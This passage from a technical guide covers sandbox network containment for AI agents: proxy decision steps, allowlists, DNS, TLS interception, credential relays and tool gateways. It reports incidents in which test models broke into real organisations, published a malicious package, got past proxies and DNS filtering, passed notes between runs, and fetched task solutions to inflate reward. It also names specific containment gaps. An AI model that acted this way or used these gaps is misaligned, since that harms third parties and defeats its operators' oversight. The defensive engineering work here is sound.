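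### Failures of the proxy and of the barrier

The table lists what each design depends on and what would probably happen if it failed. These consequences are inferred from the designs, not from observed accidents.

| Enforcement | What the operator has to trust | If the proxy stops | If the barrier is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespace or virtual machine with one link | The host's kernel or the virtual-machine software, and the setup of the link | No outside connection | Programs use whatever ordinary network the host offers |
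| Firewall rule for the agent's account (Davidovich and colleagues) | The kernel, the separation between accounts, and everything that runs as root | No outside connection | Direct connections work |
| Check on system calls (Joos and Pradel) | The kernel, the supervisor, the installed system tools, and every service on loopback | No outside connection | Direct connections work |
| Separate network stack (Reflection) | The component's code, the shared egress service, and the path that leads packets to them | No outside connection for any sandbox that relies on the shared service | Direct connections work if the sandbox has another link |

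If the proxy stops, all four designs fail fairly safely. The agent can't install packages and may lose contact with its model, so somebody soon investigates. An operator can remove this safety by providing a direct route to the internet as a fallback, which is tempting when an outage has halted thousands of training runs.

A missing barrier is dangerous because everything keeps working. Programs that follow the proxy settings still use the proxy, and its log still fills with ordinary requests, so users have no reason to report a problem.

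Liu and colleagues had this problem with a different control. Their sandboxes contained copies of software projects whose recorded history included the solutions, so a setup procedure deleted the later history. They let each step of the procedure fail without stopping the run, and a failure therefore produced no warning. In one run, they didn't discover that the control was missing until after 240 training steps. A check for any remaining history revealed the failure, rather than a check that the procedure had reported success.

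A barrier can be missing without any sign, so it is worth having a second one that the same mistake can't remove. Docker advises customers to treat network policies as "one layer of security, not the only layer" and relies on the virtual machine for the main isolation. The proxy and firewall in *Permission Denied* share a kernel, and both depend on the agent not becoming root. If the agent did become root, a default-deny rule in the surrounding network would still hold. The sandbox's firewall would in turn protect against an engineer forgetting to apply the network rule.

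Closing every other route doesn't fix a flaw in the proxy itself, such as the one OpenAI's agents used in July 2026. Defending against such a flaw requires another barrier beyond the proxy to limit where the proxy can connect.

### Testing the barrier

Davidovich and colleagues test every sandbox before the agent starts. Direct probes attempt each forbidden operation and confirm that it fails. Adversarial probes try less obvious ways around the restrictions, for example by acting through a second program. Enablement probes confirm that permitted operations still succeed, because a sandbox with a broken network connection would pass any test that checked only that forbidden operations fail.

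If a required probe fails, the system discards the sandbox and prepares another, and the failure doesn't count against the agent. The system also deletes the probes' working files, so the agent finds no trace of the tests.

The start-up test in *Arctic-SWE* is narrower. Each sandbox tries to connect to three addresses used by cloud metadata services, which give a machine information about itself and sometimes credentials. If any connection succeeds, the run fails. This is an easy way to detect that the network policy is not in force. But a faulty policy that blocked those three addresses and left the rest of the internet open would pass, so it would be worth trying an ordinary outside site as well.

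Tests at start-up can't detect a rule that disappears an hour later, and they can't cover every method of bypass. Passing them therefore doesn't prove that the system is secure, as Anderson's panel said of attacks by testers. Davidovich and colleagues say that they measured how much the restrictions reduced performance, not how secure the restrictions were.

To measure that effect, they tested twelve models on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Each model had three attempts at each task under each of three policies. The first policy imposed no restrictions, and the second removed root access. The third and strictest added the compulsory proxy with an allowlist, made most of the file system read-only and tightened the limits on privileges.

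Under the strictest policy, every model's success rate fell, by about 7 to 18 percentage points, and every model cost more to run, by 16% to 167%. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of the network rules, because the policy changed several things at once. Seven tasks became impossible, only one of them purely because of the network. Liu and colleagues had a smaller loss of this kind. They had to drop nine of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, because their tests needed live websites.

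The agents' behaviour matters more for the design of a barrier. Nobody told them about the restrictions, which appeared as ordinary errors. Under the strictest policy, about a third of attempts hit at least one block, most often a network block. Attempts that hit any network blocks averaged 10.5 of them, compared with 1.4 for privilege blocks. On tasks that were still solvable, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, but more runs timed out or ended in a wrong solution.

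Davidovich and colleagues also ran one model 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy and read all 200 records. Almost all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building tools from source code when a download failed. An employer would want the same resourcefulness from a programmer, and it needn't involve any wish to escape. But it means agents test a barrier far more than ordinary software does, since ordinary software usually reports an error and stops. If the barrier has a gap, a persistent agent may well find it during normal work.

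### The evaluations at Irregular

In some security tests in 2026, a misconfiguration connected the test machines to the live internet, so the models had open access although they had been told in their instructions that they had none. The tests took place at Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models for their developers. They were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into simulated computers to find a hidden piece of data.

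Anthropic began reviewing its past cybersecurity evaluations after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment, and published the results on 30 July. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found six runs, involving three models, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

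The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company in the exercise shared its name with a real internet domain. In four runs the model failed to reach the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in through weak passwords and services that required no login. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the Python registry. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to go further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 online targets and compromised one company's application, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026). The model stopped when it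 concluded that the system was real and had nothing to do with the exercise.

OpenAI (2026) reported a similar incident on 4 August. Its models were also working in Irregular's environment with a prompt that ruled out internet access, and a fictional target again shared its name with a real domain. One model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. OpenAI pointed out that this involved no sophisticated escape. In a separate case on the same page, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so the problem was what the agents did with it.

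The instruction about internet access probably made matters worse at Irregular. A model told that it had no internet access could infer that any system it reached was part of the simulation and that attacking it was the task. Hamit reports that Anthropic's models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. A correct prompt might have made them more careful, but their behaviour was too inconsistent to rely on. The research model stopped after recognising a real system, but Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was probably real. In some runs, it reasoned that the company must have been included on purpose.

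Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck said in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* that "a model's own judgement is not a containment control". He recommended a network that denies outbound connections by default and logs every attempt.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs because access was possible, and six of them, about one in 23,500, ended in a break-in. This isn't the rate at which agents misuse an open connection. The six would not include a run in which a model had access but never noticed it, or used it only to read web pages.

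The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't discover any of them until 24 July, a day after suspicious transcripts led it to halt its cybersecurity evaluations. Two of the affected organisations hadn't detected anything before Anthropic contacted them. A proxy's log would not have helped, because it records only traffic that goes through the proxy. The log can be empty even if the agent reached the internet another way. Trying to reach an outside address at the start of each run would probably have exposed the open connection months earlier.

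SC Media reports that Anthropic attributed the error to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. When one company writes the prompt and another builds the network, each can assume that the other has checked the isolation. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It promised to check its partners' infrastructure more rigorously and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. OpenAI said it would review how it and outside testers agree on isolation, monitoring and stop conditions. Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards to the environment.

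## How the proxy decides which requests pass

With every other route closed, what an agent can reach depends on the proxy's rules and on how much of each request the proxy can read. The proxy can't enforce a rule against uploading files if it can read only the name of the site.

### The decision procedure

Proxies differ in detail, but a careful one handles a web request in roughly these steps:

1. Identify the sandbox that sent the request and load the rules for that run.
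2. Read the name and port that the request asks for. If no rule could permit the name, refuse the request and go to step 8.
3. Look up the name's address at the proxy.
4. Refuse the request if the address is internal, which covers the operator's private network, the proxy's own machine and cloud metadata services.
5. If the connection is encrypted, compare the requested name with the name in the opening message of the handshake, and refuse the request if they differ.
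6. Go through the rules in order and apply the first one that matches. If none matches, refuse the request.
7. Forward the request to the address already checked, redirect it to an internal mirror, or return an error.
8. Record the sandbox, the request, the outcome and the reason.

Steps 3 and 4 protect the operator's machines. The proxy usually sits on the operator's network, so it can connect to systems that the sandbox can't. Whoever controls a permitted domain chooses the address that DNS returns for it, and could choose an internal one. A proxy that checked only the name would then fetch data from a private system and return it to the agent. The proxy must also connect to the address it checked, because a second lookup might return a different one.

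Step 5 is necessary because a program that opens an encrypted connection through a proxy normally names its destination twice. It first sends a CONNECT request, which asks the proxy for a tunnel to a given host and port. It then begins the TLS handshake inside the tunnel, and the opening message normally repeats the host's name unencrypted so that a server with many sites can present the right certificate. If the names differ, the program may be using a permitted name to reach a different site on the same servers.

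In step 6, the proxy applies the first rule that matches, so an exception has to come before the general permission it limits. The proxy makes this decision once, when the tunnel opens, unless it decrypts traffic. In that case, it has to repeat the step for every request, since one connection can carry many.

### Rules about addresses

The rules in step 6 can depend on different parts of a request, and the choice determines what they can tell apart.

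| The rule depends on | It can separate | It can't separate | Must the proxy decrypt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and port | One server from another | Sites that share a server | No |
| Name | One site from another | Reading from a site and sending data to it | No |
| Method and path | A download from an upload, or one project from another on the same site | Harmless and harmful text in requests of the same form | Yes |
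| Body | Requests that contain particular content, such as a known password | Ordinary content and content that the agent has disguised | Yes |

IP addresses are the easiest to check, because any firewall can read them, but they are hard for a person to judge. INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* rejected approving addresses one at a time in a firewall, partly because there was no way to tell which site each address belonged to.

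A service's address can also change. A fixed list of addresses then blocks the service at its new address and may admit whatever takes over the old one. For this reason, Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, considers address rules insufficient for agents on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. The paper's proposed framework uses network filters that accept names instead.

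Such a filter still works with addresses. It watches the answers to DNS lookups and permits connections to the addresses that currently belong to a permitted name. It can therefore follow a site whose address changes, but it can't separate two sites that share an address. Podala Narasimha reports that Google's version tracks at most 50 addresses for each name, and that Microsoft warns of possible slowdowns above roughly 1,000 requests per second from one group of containers. The network rules built into Amazon's service don't accept names, so an operator there has to add a separate filter or send everything through a proxy.

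### Rules about names

A proxy receives the hostname directly in the CONNECT request, so it doesn't have to infer it from an IP address. INNOQ's developer used Squid, an established open-source proxy, with a very short set of rules. Squid accepted only CONNECT requests to the standard port for encrypted web traffic, and only for hosts on a list. It refused everything else and logged each refusal, so the developer could see whether a legitimate site was missing from the list. The list had 12 entries and rarely needed changing, because the developer's agents didn't search the web and needed little besides their model providers and the package registries.

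Davidovich and colleagues wanted a list that would suit many kinds of programming work, so they adapted the default list from the cloud version of Claude Code. This gave them 205 entries, including package registries, code-hosting sites, documentation and large cloud services. They also added the address of whichever company supplied the agent's software.

The list treats a host and its subdomains separately. The entry `openrouter.ai` matches only that exact name, while `*.openrouter.ai` matches subdomains such as `api.openrouter.ai` but not `openrouter.ai` itself. Some other software differs. In Squid, for example, an entry that starts with a dot covers both the domain and its subdomains. A proxy must also compare whole parts of a name, because checking only whether a name ends in "example.com" would admit "notexample.com", which a stranger could register.

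Davidovich and colleagues deliberately didn't fit their list to the test tasks. The official solutions to 36 of the 89 tasks fetched something from a total of 30 domains, and the list covered only nine of them. Only one task became impossible for this reason, because a permitted host offered an equivalent for every other missing domain. For example, the list left out the usual source of packages for R, a statistical programming language, but a permitted registry had the same packages.

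A fixed list of permitted sites can still allow useful work, but it does little to control what an agent can obtain. The list in this case left out Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, but the researchers' own solutions to two tasks obtained identical copies of model files that Hugging Face distributes, one through Amazon's cloud storage and the other through GitHub. Blocking a site because of what it contains can fail if permitted sites hold copies of the same material.

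SplitBench, a system for grading coding agents, uses a separate list of permitted host names for each task. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that rejects a permitted name if it resolves to an internal address or if the handshake specifies a different host. Even if an attacker took over the proxy, firewall rules on the machine that runs SplitBench would still stop the proxy from reaching that machine or any private address.

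The proxy that Houlamy and colleagues describe checks the site name in the handshake, but it can't read the name given again in the web request inside the encrypted tunnel. A large hosting company may serve thousands of customers from the same machines, so a request sent under a permitted name could reach another customer's site. Their conclusion that a permitted name "cannot hide another destination" is therefore right only for the destination of the connection. Many hosting companies refuse a request when the two names don't match, but the proxy's operator has to rely on them to do so.

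There is also no test of how well SplitBench's proxy resists attack. The researchers had a model try 360 times to get passing grades without solving the tasks, but they told it not to attack the proxy. They reviewed the proxy's code themselves instead. They found that no attempt passed by exploiting a flaw in SplitBench, which supports the grading method but provides little evidence about the network controls.

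### What encryption hides

Once a tunnel is open, a proxy that doesn't decrypt it can see how much data passes and when, but not the method, path or body of any request. It can't tell whether an agent on a code-hosting site is reading documentation, downloading the solution to its task or uploading a private file. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in SplitBench, where allowing a domain gives the agent access to the whole service.

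TLS interception closes much of the gap. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority, and each program checks a trust store, a list of the authorities it accepts. To intercept traffic, the operator creates a new authority and adds it to the trust stores in the sandbox, so programs there accept the certificates it signs.

The proxy can then sign its own certificate for pypi.org. Pip accepts this certificate, so the proxy can read pip's requests before encrypting them again for the real site. The proxy has to check the real site's certificate itself.

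A computer may have several trust stores, which makes interception harder. Reflection installed its certificate authority in the operating system's store and in the separate stores of certain programming languages, and configured the common package managers to use it. Applications with their own stores needed further work. Some programs also use certificate pinning, meaning they accept only a certificate or key that the developer chose in advance. Strict pinning is incompatible with interception, so the operator has to block the program or let its traffic through after checking only the name.

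INNOQ's developer decided that configuring all the trust stores on one virtual machine wasn't worth the trouble. A company that trains models has a better reason to do it. Reflection, for example, builds its sandboxes from shared images, so it can presumably make most of the changes once and reuse them in every sandbox.

Interception also makes a compromised proxy much more dangerous. An attacker who takes over a proxy that checks only names can see where the traffic goes and block it, but TLS still protects the contents. With interception, the attacker can read and alter those contents, including passwords. Programs in the sandbox also can no longer check the real site's certificate, so if the proxy fails to check it properly, they may accept software from an impostor without warning.

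Anyone who has the authority's private key can impersonate any website to a machine that trusts the authority. The key therefore has to stay out of the sandboxes, and the operator's other computers shouldn't trust the authority.

Letting the proxy read traffic so it can apply finer rules is clearly worthwhile if an agent mainly downloads public software, because little of that traffic is sensitive. The choice is harder if the agent handles customers' data. The finer rules help prevent leaks, but all the data passing through the proxy can also leak from there at once.

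Even a proxy that reads everything can misjudge a request. A GET request can send out information in its URL, and a request body may contain a secret in a format that no filter recognises. AgentBouncer uses a language model to judge some requests by their meaning, but most of the policies below depend only on a request's form.

### Name lookups

Rules about web requests don't automatically cover DNS lookups, which normally travel separately on port 53. Whoever makes a lookup can put information in the name being looked up. If the DNS system has no stored answer for that name, it passes the query to the servers responsible for the domain, so the domain's owner can receive the information and send some back in the answer. This is called DNS tunnelling, and it doesn't require any web requests.

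INNOQ's firewall rules force the virtual machine's web traffic through Squid but allow lookups to any DNS server. The developer names DNS tunnelling as a gap still to close. OpenAI also had a DNS problem on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training got past the company's filtering.

Even when a sandbox has to use the operator's own DNS server, its queries can reach a domain's owner, because an ordinary DNS server forwards queries for names it doesn't recognise. The sample policy in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* makes the sandbox use the operator's server but lets agents look up any name. It would be safer if agents could look up only the names they are allowed to contact.

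A proxy can create the same leak if it looks up every name before checking its rules, so in step 2 it refuses names that no rule could allow before looking them up. Wildcard entries weaken this protection. If the list permits `*.example.com`, the agent can put any text in front of the domain, and the proxy will look up the result. The text goes only to the servers responsible for example.com, but for some domains those servers belong to a cloud provider with millions of customers.

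The simplest solution is to provide no DNS in the sandbox and leave lookups to the proxy, as in simedw's design. But some programs need an address before they try to connect. For these, the operator can run a small DNS server alongside the proxy. The server answers only for permitted names and does not forward queries for any others. It can return either the real address or a placeholder address that routes to the proxy, which records the name each placeholder stands for.

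Reflection's network component uses the "DNS context" of a connection. It presumably links an IP address to the domain name the sandbox looked up, so it can apply rules about names to traffic that shows only an address.

Some programs avoid port 53 by sending their DNS lookups inside encrypted web requests to a public DNS service. Default deny blocks these like any other request to an unlisted host. The operator only has to make sure no broad allowlist entry includes such a service.

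### Rules about methods and paths

The most detailed policy of this kind comes from General Reasoning, a company that trained groups of agents to work together. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, explain that the agents kept finding the solutions to their programming tasks. The company removed the solutions from the copies of software projects in the sandboxes, but some agents obtained them from the internet. In one audit, agents had fetched the original project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the others.

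To block this route, the company disabled network access where it could. But some tasks would have failed without a connection because they needed to download a project, its libraries or a trained model. Zarov and colleagues concluded that network access needs a policy rather than a simple on/off setting.

Each sandbox has its own policy. The policy starts with an ordered list of rules that permit or refuse requests by host, path and method, followed by ready-made groups of rules for common package registries. Any request that matches no rule is refused. The proxy decrypts the traffic and checks every request against the policy. In machine-learning tasks, for example, the policy permits Python packages and trained models but refuses datasets from Hugging Face.

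The order of the rules matters, for example, in tasks that use the programming language Go. Go programmers usually download libraries from one public server, which can supply any version of a public project, including versions made after the task's starting point. An agent could use it to get the finished fix for its own task. The company therefore puts rules that block the task's project, and other people's copies of it, before the group of rules that allows Go libraries in general.

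This is a sensible compromise, but it reverses default deny within the Go server, where everything is available unless somebody has listed it as prohibited. If the company misses a copy of the project, the agent can download it and people might not notice. Saltzer and Schroeder objected to lists of prohibitions for this reason. Permitting only the libraries a task needs would be safer, but somebody would have to work out that list for every task.

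Rules about paths can also fail because servers often accept several spellings of the same path. The proxy needs to convert each path to a standard form before comparing it with a rule. Otherwise, it may not recognise another spelling of a forbidden path.

When the proxy refuses a request, it immediately returns an error that gives the reason. Without an answer, a program may wait a long time before giving up, which wastes part of the run. Davidovich and colleagues also returned an immediate error, but without a reason. In 31 of 36 attempts at one task, agents got this error when they tried to reach the main servers for R packages. They tried one server after another until they found the package on a permitted one. An explanation might have saved them some effort, but it would also help an agent that wanted to get round the rules work out what they were.

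General Reasoning's proxy also has an audit mode, which lets every request through but records the ones it would have refused. Operators can use it to find out what a task needs before they enforce a new policy. Because this mode blocks nothing, it is suitable only for runs in which the operator could accept unrestricted access.

A sandbox's policy can change while the sandbox is running. Setup often needs wider access than the task itself, so the company uses one policy during setup and switches to another before the agent's first command. The agent can't begin until the new policy is in force and the proxy has closed every connection that began under the old one, including those still waiting for a reply. Otherwise, a program started during setup could leave a tunnel open for the agent to use, even though the new policy wouldn't allow it.

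The switch controls only later traffic. Anything the setup phase downloaded stays in the sandbox, even a malicious package or a copy of the answer.

Reflection splits the decision between a component attached to each sandbox and a shared egress service. The component permits or blocks each connection based on the destination, the protocol, the DNS context and, where necessary, the identity given in the TLS handshake. The tunnel to the egress service carries the sandbox's identity and information about its policy, so the service can handle each request correctly and record which sandbox sent it.

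A network component outside the sandbox adds the label that identifies the source of a request, so an agent inside cannot alter it. In simedw's design, programs inside the sandbox instead present a token to the proxy, which an agent could read and perhaps pass to another run.

Reflection's rules can also redirect requests. For example, a request for a package can go to an internal mirror or to a snapshot, which preserves a registry as it was at a particular time. A snapshot from before the fix was published can prevent an agent from installing a later version that contains the answer. This is neater than General Reasoning's list of forbidden paths because nobody has to identify every copy of the project, but it doesn't suit an agent that needs current software.

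### A worked policy

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in an imaginary Go library called `example.org/parser`. It may need other Go libraries, some Python packages and a reference manual. The proxy decrypts traffic, and the operator writes five rules:

1. Refuse any request to `proxy.golang.org`, the public server for Go libraries, if the path begins with `/example.org/parser`.
2. Permit GET requests to `proxy.golang.org`.
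3. Redirect GET requests for `pypi.org` to the internal package mirror.
4. Permit GET requests to `docs.example.com` if the path begins with `/reference/`.
5. Refuse everything else.

The agent's programs then make five GET requests and one POST request, which sends data to the server in its body.

| Request | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GET `proxy.golang.org/golang.org/x/text/@v/list` | Forwarded | Rule 1 covers a different path, so rule 2 applies |
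| GET `proxy.golang.org/example.org/parser/@v/list` | Refused | Rule 1 matches first |
| GET `pypi.org/simple/pandas/` | Redirected to the mirror | Rule 3 applies |
| POST `docs.example.com/reference/search` | Refused | Rule 4 covers only GET requests, so rule 5 applies |
| GET `files.example.net/data.csv` | Refused without a DNS lookup | No rule could permit this host |
| GET `docs.example.com/reference/index.html`, when DNS gives the address 10.0.0.8 | Refused | The address is internal, so the proxy never reaches rule 4 |

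If the operator swapped the first two rules, the second request would succeed and the agent could download the finished fix. The list would look almost the same, with the same five rules, which is a good reason to test a policy with requests that should fail.

A proxy that didn't decrypt traffic could still refuse the last two requests, because it would need only the name and the address. But it couldn't distinguish the two requests to `proxy.golang.org`. The operator would have to permit both and expose the answer, or refuse both and block the agent from every Go library on that server. If the operator permitted `docs.example.com`, the POST request to it would also succeed.

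The redirection would also fail because pip would require a certificate for pypi.org, which the mirror couldn't provide. The operator would have to configure pip to contact the mirror by the mirror's own hostname.

The refused POST request may have been harmless, since the agent was probably searching the manual. The operator could add a rule that permits POST requests to that one path. The agent could then send its own text to the site, and the proxy could check the form of each search but not why the agent made it.

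Rule 1 blocks only the path it names. If someone had published a copy of the library as `example.net/parser`, rule 2 would let the agent download it. General Reasoning also lists the known copies. To do the same, the operator here would need to search for copies before the agent does.

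## Credentials, model access and tools that run outside the sandbox

A proxy's rules limit what an agent can contact from its sandbox, but a password or access key works from anywhere the service accepts it. An agent with a key to its company's code repository can do anything there that the key allows. If the key leaks, whoever gets it can use it from their own computer, and that traffic doesn't pass through the proxy.

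In GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts for software projects, keys are stored in environment variables and configuration files that every program on the machine can read. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to make an agent collect these keys and publish them in a bug report or comment on GitHub. An allowlist wouldn't prevent this if the agent needs access to GitHub for its work.

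The safest place for a key is therefore outside the sandbox. A relay forwards requests to one fixed service, such as a model provider, and adds the key after each request leaves the sandbox. The agent can use the service during its run without holding a key that it could leak.

### One model request

OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, includes a relay for model requests, which is described in NVIDIA's *Inference Routing*. The operator can choose the provider, such as Anthropic.

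The agent's runtime sends a POST request for `/v1/messages` to `inference.local`, an address that OpenShell provides inside the sandbox. The body contains the conversation so far, the tools the model may use and a model name. Some client software won't start without a key, so the runtime supplies a dummy one, such as "unused".

The relay accepts only requests whose method and path are on a short list. For Anthropic, the only entry is POST to `/v1/messages`. The relay discards the dummy key and every header except the two that give the API version and any beta features in use. It replaces the model name with the one the operator chose, adds the real key and sends the request to Anthropic.

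The relay streams the reply back as the model produces it, and the runtime acts on it as usual. If the operator changes the key, running sandboxes switch to the new one within about five seconds, without a restart.

A provider's customers often share one host, so an allowlist entry for that host admits requests made with anybody's key. Anthropic warns that a command in the sandbox could use this to send data to an account outside the organisation. OpenShell's relay also prevents this, because it discards the sandbox's own key and sends every request to the operator's account.

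The relay protects the operator only if the sandbox has no other way to reach the provider. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces default-deny networking* (2026) describes the relay's address as the only destination that OpenShell permits without an explicit rule. But an operator can also permit the provider's public address, and requests sent there bypass the relay's checks.

Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design gives each agent short-lived cloud credentials instead of hiding them. The credentials can only be used to call a model, so a thief would gain little from them. However, the agent contacts the cloud company's shared model host directly, which leaves it open to the problem Anthropic describes. The design can optionally send model requests through a gateway.

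A relay doesn't necessarily identify which program in the sandbox is calling it. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that its relay does not authenticate callers to guard against code already running in the agent's container. A malicious package could therefore send model requests at the operator's expense. The agent can also write its own requests, so turning off a feature in the runtime's settings doesn't reliably stop the agent from using it, and the relay has to enforce the restriction.

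### Placeholders for other keys

Agents often need keys for services other than the model. OpenShell gives the sandbox a placeholder for each key, and programs use the placeholder as if it were real. The proxy replaces it with the real key just before forwarding the request.

According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, a request that uses a key goes through only if the network rules permit the program and the destination, and the key is tied to that destination's host, port and path. The built-in settings for GitHub tie its keys to `github.com` and `api.github.com`. If an agent sends a key's placeholder to another permitted site, the proxy rejects the request. If the sandbox held the real key, an allowlist alone would let the agent send it to that site.

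The proxy can only replace a placeholder that it can read, so this method doesn't work on encrypted traffic that the proxy doesn't decrypt. Replacing the placeholder also isn't enough for some services, such as Amazon's cloud, where a program signs each request with its secret key and never sends the key. A signature made with a placeholder is invalid, so OpenShell's proxy signs the request again with the real key.

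OpenShell doesn't rewrite replies, so if a service repeated the key in its reply, the real key would enter the sandbox. Logins can also bring real credentials into the sandbox, because a successful login often returns a new token. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar proxy that normally hides such tokens but has an option to pass the real ones into the sandbox. Docker acknowledges that this option weakens the isolation.

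### Tools hosted by the model provider

Model providers also offer tools that run on their own computers, such as Anthropic's web search, page retrieval and code execution. The runtime specifies these tools in the body of an ordinary model request, and the provider runs them and returns the results. The sandbox's proxy handles only the connection to the provider, so the provider's searches and page downloads do not pass through it.

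Transitive access means reaching the internet indirectly through a permitted service. An agent whose only connection is to a model provider may still be able to look up the answer to its test this way. Its search terms also leave the operator's control.

OpenShell's check on methods and paths can't by itself stop a model request from using hosted tools such as web search, because the request has the same method and path with or without them. The relay has to read the request body and refuse or remove the tools, or the operator has to disable them at the provider.

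A tool's name doesn't show where it runs. In Claude Desktop's Cowork mode, which lets Claude carry out tasks on a user's computer, a company can set an allowlist for network access. Anthropic says the allowlist's effect depends on how the company has set up each tool.

| Tool | Where it runs | Does the allowlist apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | In the sandbox | Yes, except for hosts that a plugin declares for its own command-line tool |
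| Page retrieval, standard version | In the desktop app | Yes, including after a redirect |
| Page retrieval, company's version | On the company's server | No |
| Web search, provider's version | At the model provider | No |
| Web search, built-in version | In the desktop app | No |

The standard retrieval tool runs outside the sandbox but still follows the sandbox's rules. The app checks every address before fetching it, and the model can choose only the address, not the headers, body or credentials. A company that uses its own server instead has to add equivalent checks to it, or an agent could use that server to reach internal systems.

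One run of an agent could also leave notes for another in the provider's storage, even if the operator destroys the sandbox after each run. Anthropic's *Files API* lets customers upload documents once and refer to them in later requests. Any API key for a workspace, a division of a customer's account, gives access to every file in it. Customers can't download files they have uploaded, but a later request can give those files to a model to read.

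Anthropic recommends a separate workspace for each customer of an application. An organisation can have up to 100 workspaces unless it arranges for more, which is enough for a modest number of customers but not for an evaluation with thousands of runs. Refusing storage requests at the relay is simpler. Shared credentials can cause the same problem at other services. For example, OpenAI's agents used a package mirror's shared credentials to pass notes between runs.

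The relay in SplitBench, Houlamy and colleagues' grading system for coding agents, forwards only requests for model output by default, so agents can't use the provider's storage or hosted tools. An operator can turn the tools back on, but SplitBench's network policy doesn't cover their traffic.

Losing web search seems to have little effect on how well models do programming tasks. Houlamy and colleagues had two models attempt about 180 tasks, twice in the original benchmarks and twice in SplitBench. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 241 times in the originals and 243 times in SplitBench, while GPT 6.1 Sol passed 284 and 274 times. SplitBench also limited other network access, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of losing web search. That effect would presumably be worse on research tasks.

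SplitBench's relay also records every model request. A reviewer looking for cheating can compare this record with the agent's transcript, which is less reliable because the agent writes it. As with the proxy, the only evidence that the relay is secure is the researchers' own review of its code.

### Tool gateways

A placeholder keeps a key secret, but the agent still writes the request and can do whatever the key and the proxy's rules permit. A tool gateway gives the agent less freedom. The agent asks for a named action, such as restarting a program, and a separate server performs it using its own permissions. Many of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools.

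Podala Narasimha applies this pattern to agents that maintain Kubernetes clusters. The agents can't contact the interface that controls a cluster. Tool servers hold the credentials for that interface, and a gateway checks each request before passing it to the tool servers.

Suppose an online shop's checkout starts producing errors. One agent reads the logs and summarizes them for a second agent, which plans the repair. The planning agent never sees the raw logs, because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. It asks to restart the checkout program, and the gateway sends the request to a policy engine, a program that applies the operator's rules. The rules require approval for restarts in production, so the gateway holds the request until an engineer approves it. The approval expires and covers only that action with those arguments. A tool server then performs the restart, and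 the cluster's interface checks the change again.

The gateway has to examine the arguments of each tool call because a list of permitted tools is too coarse. The same tool can increase the number of running copies of the checkout program from three to four, which is routine, or reduce it to zero, which stops customers from checking out. Podala Narasimha's sample policy rejects any request for zero copies.

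In this design, the tool server also checks the user's permissions. Otherwise, an employee who isn't allowed to restart the checkout program could have an agent do it. The gateway sends the server a token that identifies both the user and the agent, and the server performs only actions that both are allowed to take.

Tools can be dangerous because a model reads each tool's description to decide how to use it. A server's owner could get an innocent description approved and later add hidden instructions to it. The gateway therefore stores a fingerprint of the approved description and isolates the server if the description changes.

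Podala Narasimha relies on the cluster's own rules to catch any harmful request that the gateway wrongly lets through. But the sample rule applies only to accounts in the agents' part of the cluster, and the tool servers that make the changes have accounts in another part, so the rule would miss such a request. The paper's list of components does extend the rules to tool servers, so the sample is easy to fix, but an operator who copied it unchanged would lack this protection. The paper reports no attack tests and supports its design by reasoning about hypothetical attacks.

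In GitHub's agent workflows, the agent can read from GitHub, but its proposed changes wait in a buffer until it finishes. Filters then remove secrets and unwanted links, reject kinds of change that the workflow doesn't allow, and limit the number of changes, for example to three pull requests. A second AI agent looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. After these checks, separate jobs with write permission make the changes.

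The delay lets GitHub inspect everything the agent proposes before any of it takes effect. It wouldn't suit the checkout repair, because the agent has to see whether the restart worked before choosing its next step.

Both designs move power from the agent to the gateway, so the gateway has to meet the standard Anderson set for a reference monitor. GitHub's gateway starts the tool servers through the Docker socket. Access to that socket usually gives control of the whole machine, so a serious flaw in the gateway could do more damage than a leaked key.

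### Harm through permitted actions

A gateway limits a manipulated agent to a list of actions, instead of everything its keys allow. The agent could still do harm with some of those actions, such as by restarting the wrong program, writing a misleading summary or proposing a change with a subtle defect. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that a policy can forbid arguments known to be bad but can't determine whether a permitted action is wise.

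Requiring approval leaves that judgement to an engineer. The gateway shows the engineer the call's exact arguments and a preview of the change, so the decision needn't depend on what the agent claims. But the gateway also shows the agent's reasons, and an engineer who has approved fifty sensible restarts may not examine the next one closely.

GitHub's second agent doesn't tire, but by default it uses the same AI engine as the first, so text that misled the first agent might also mislead the second.

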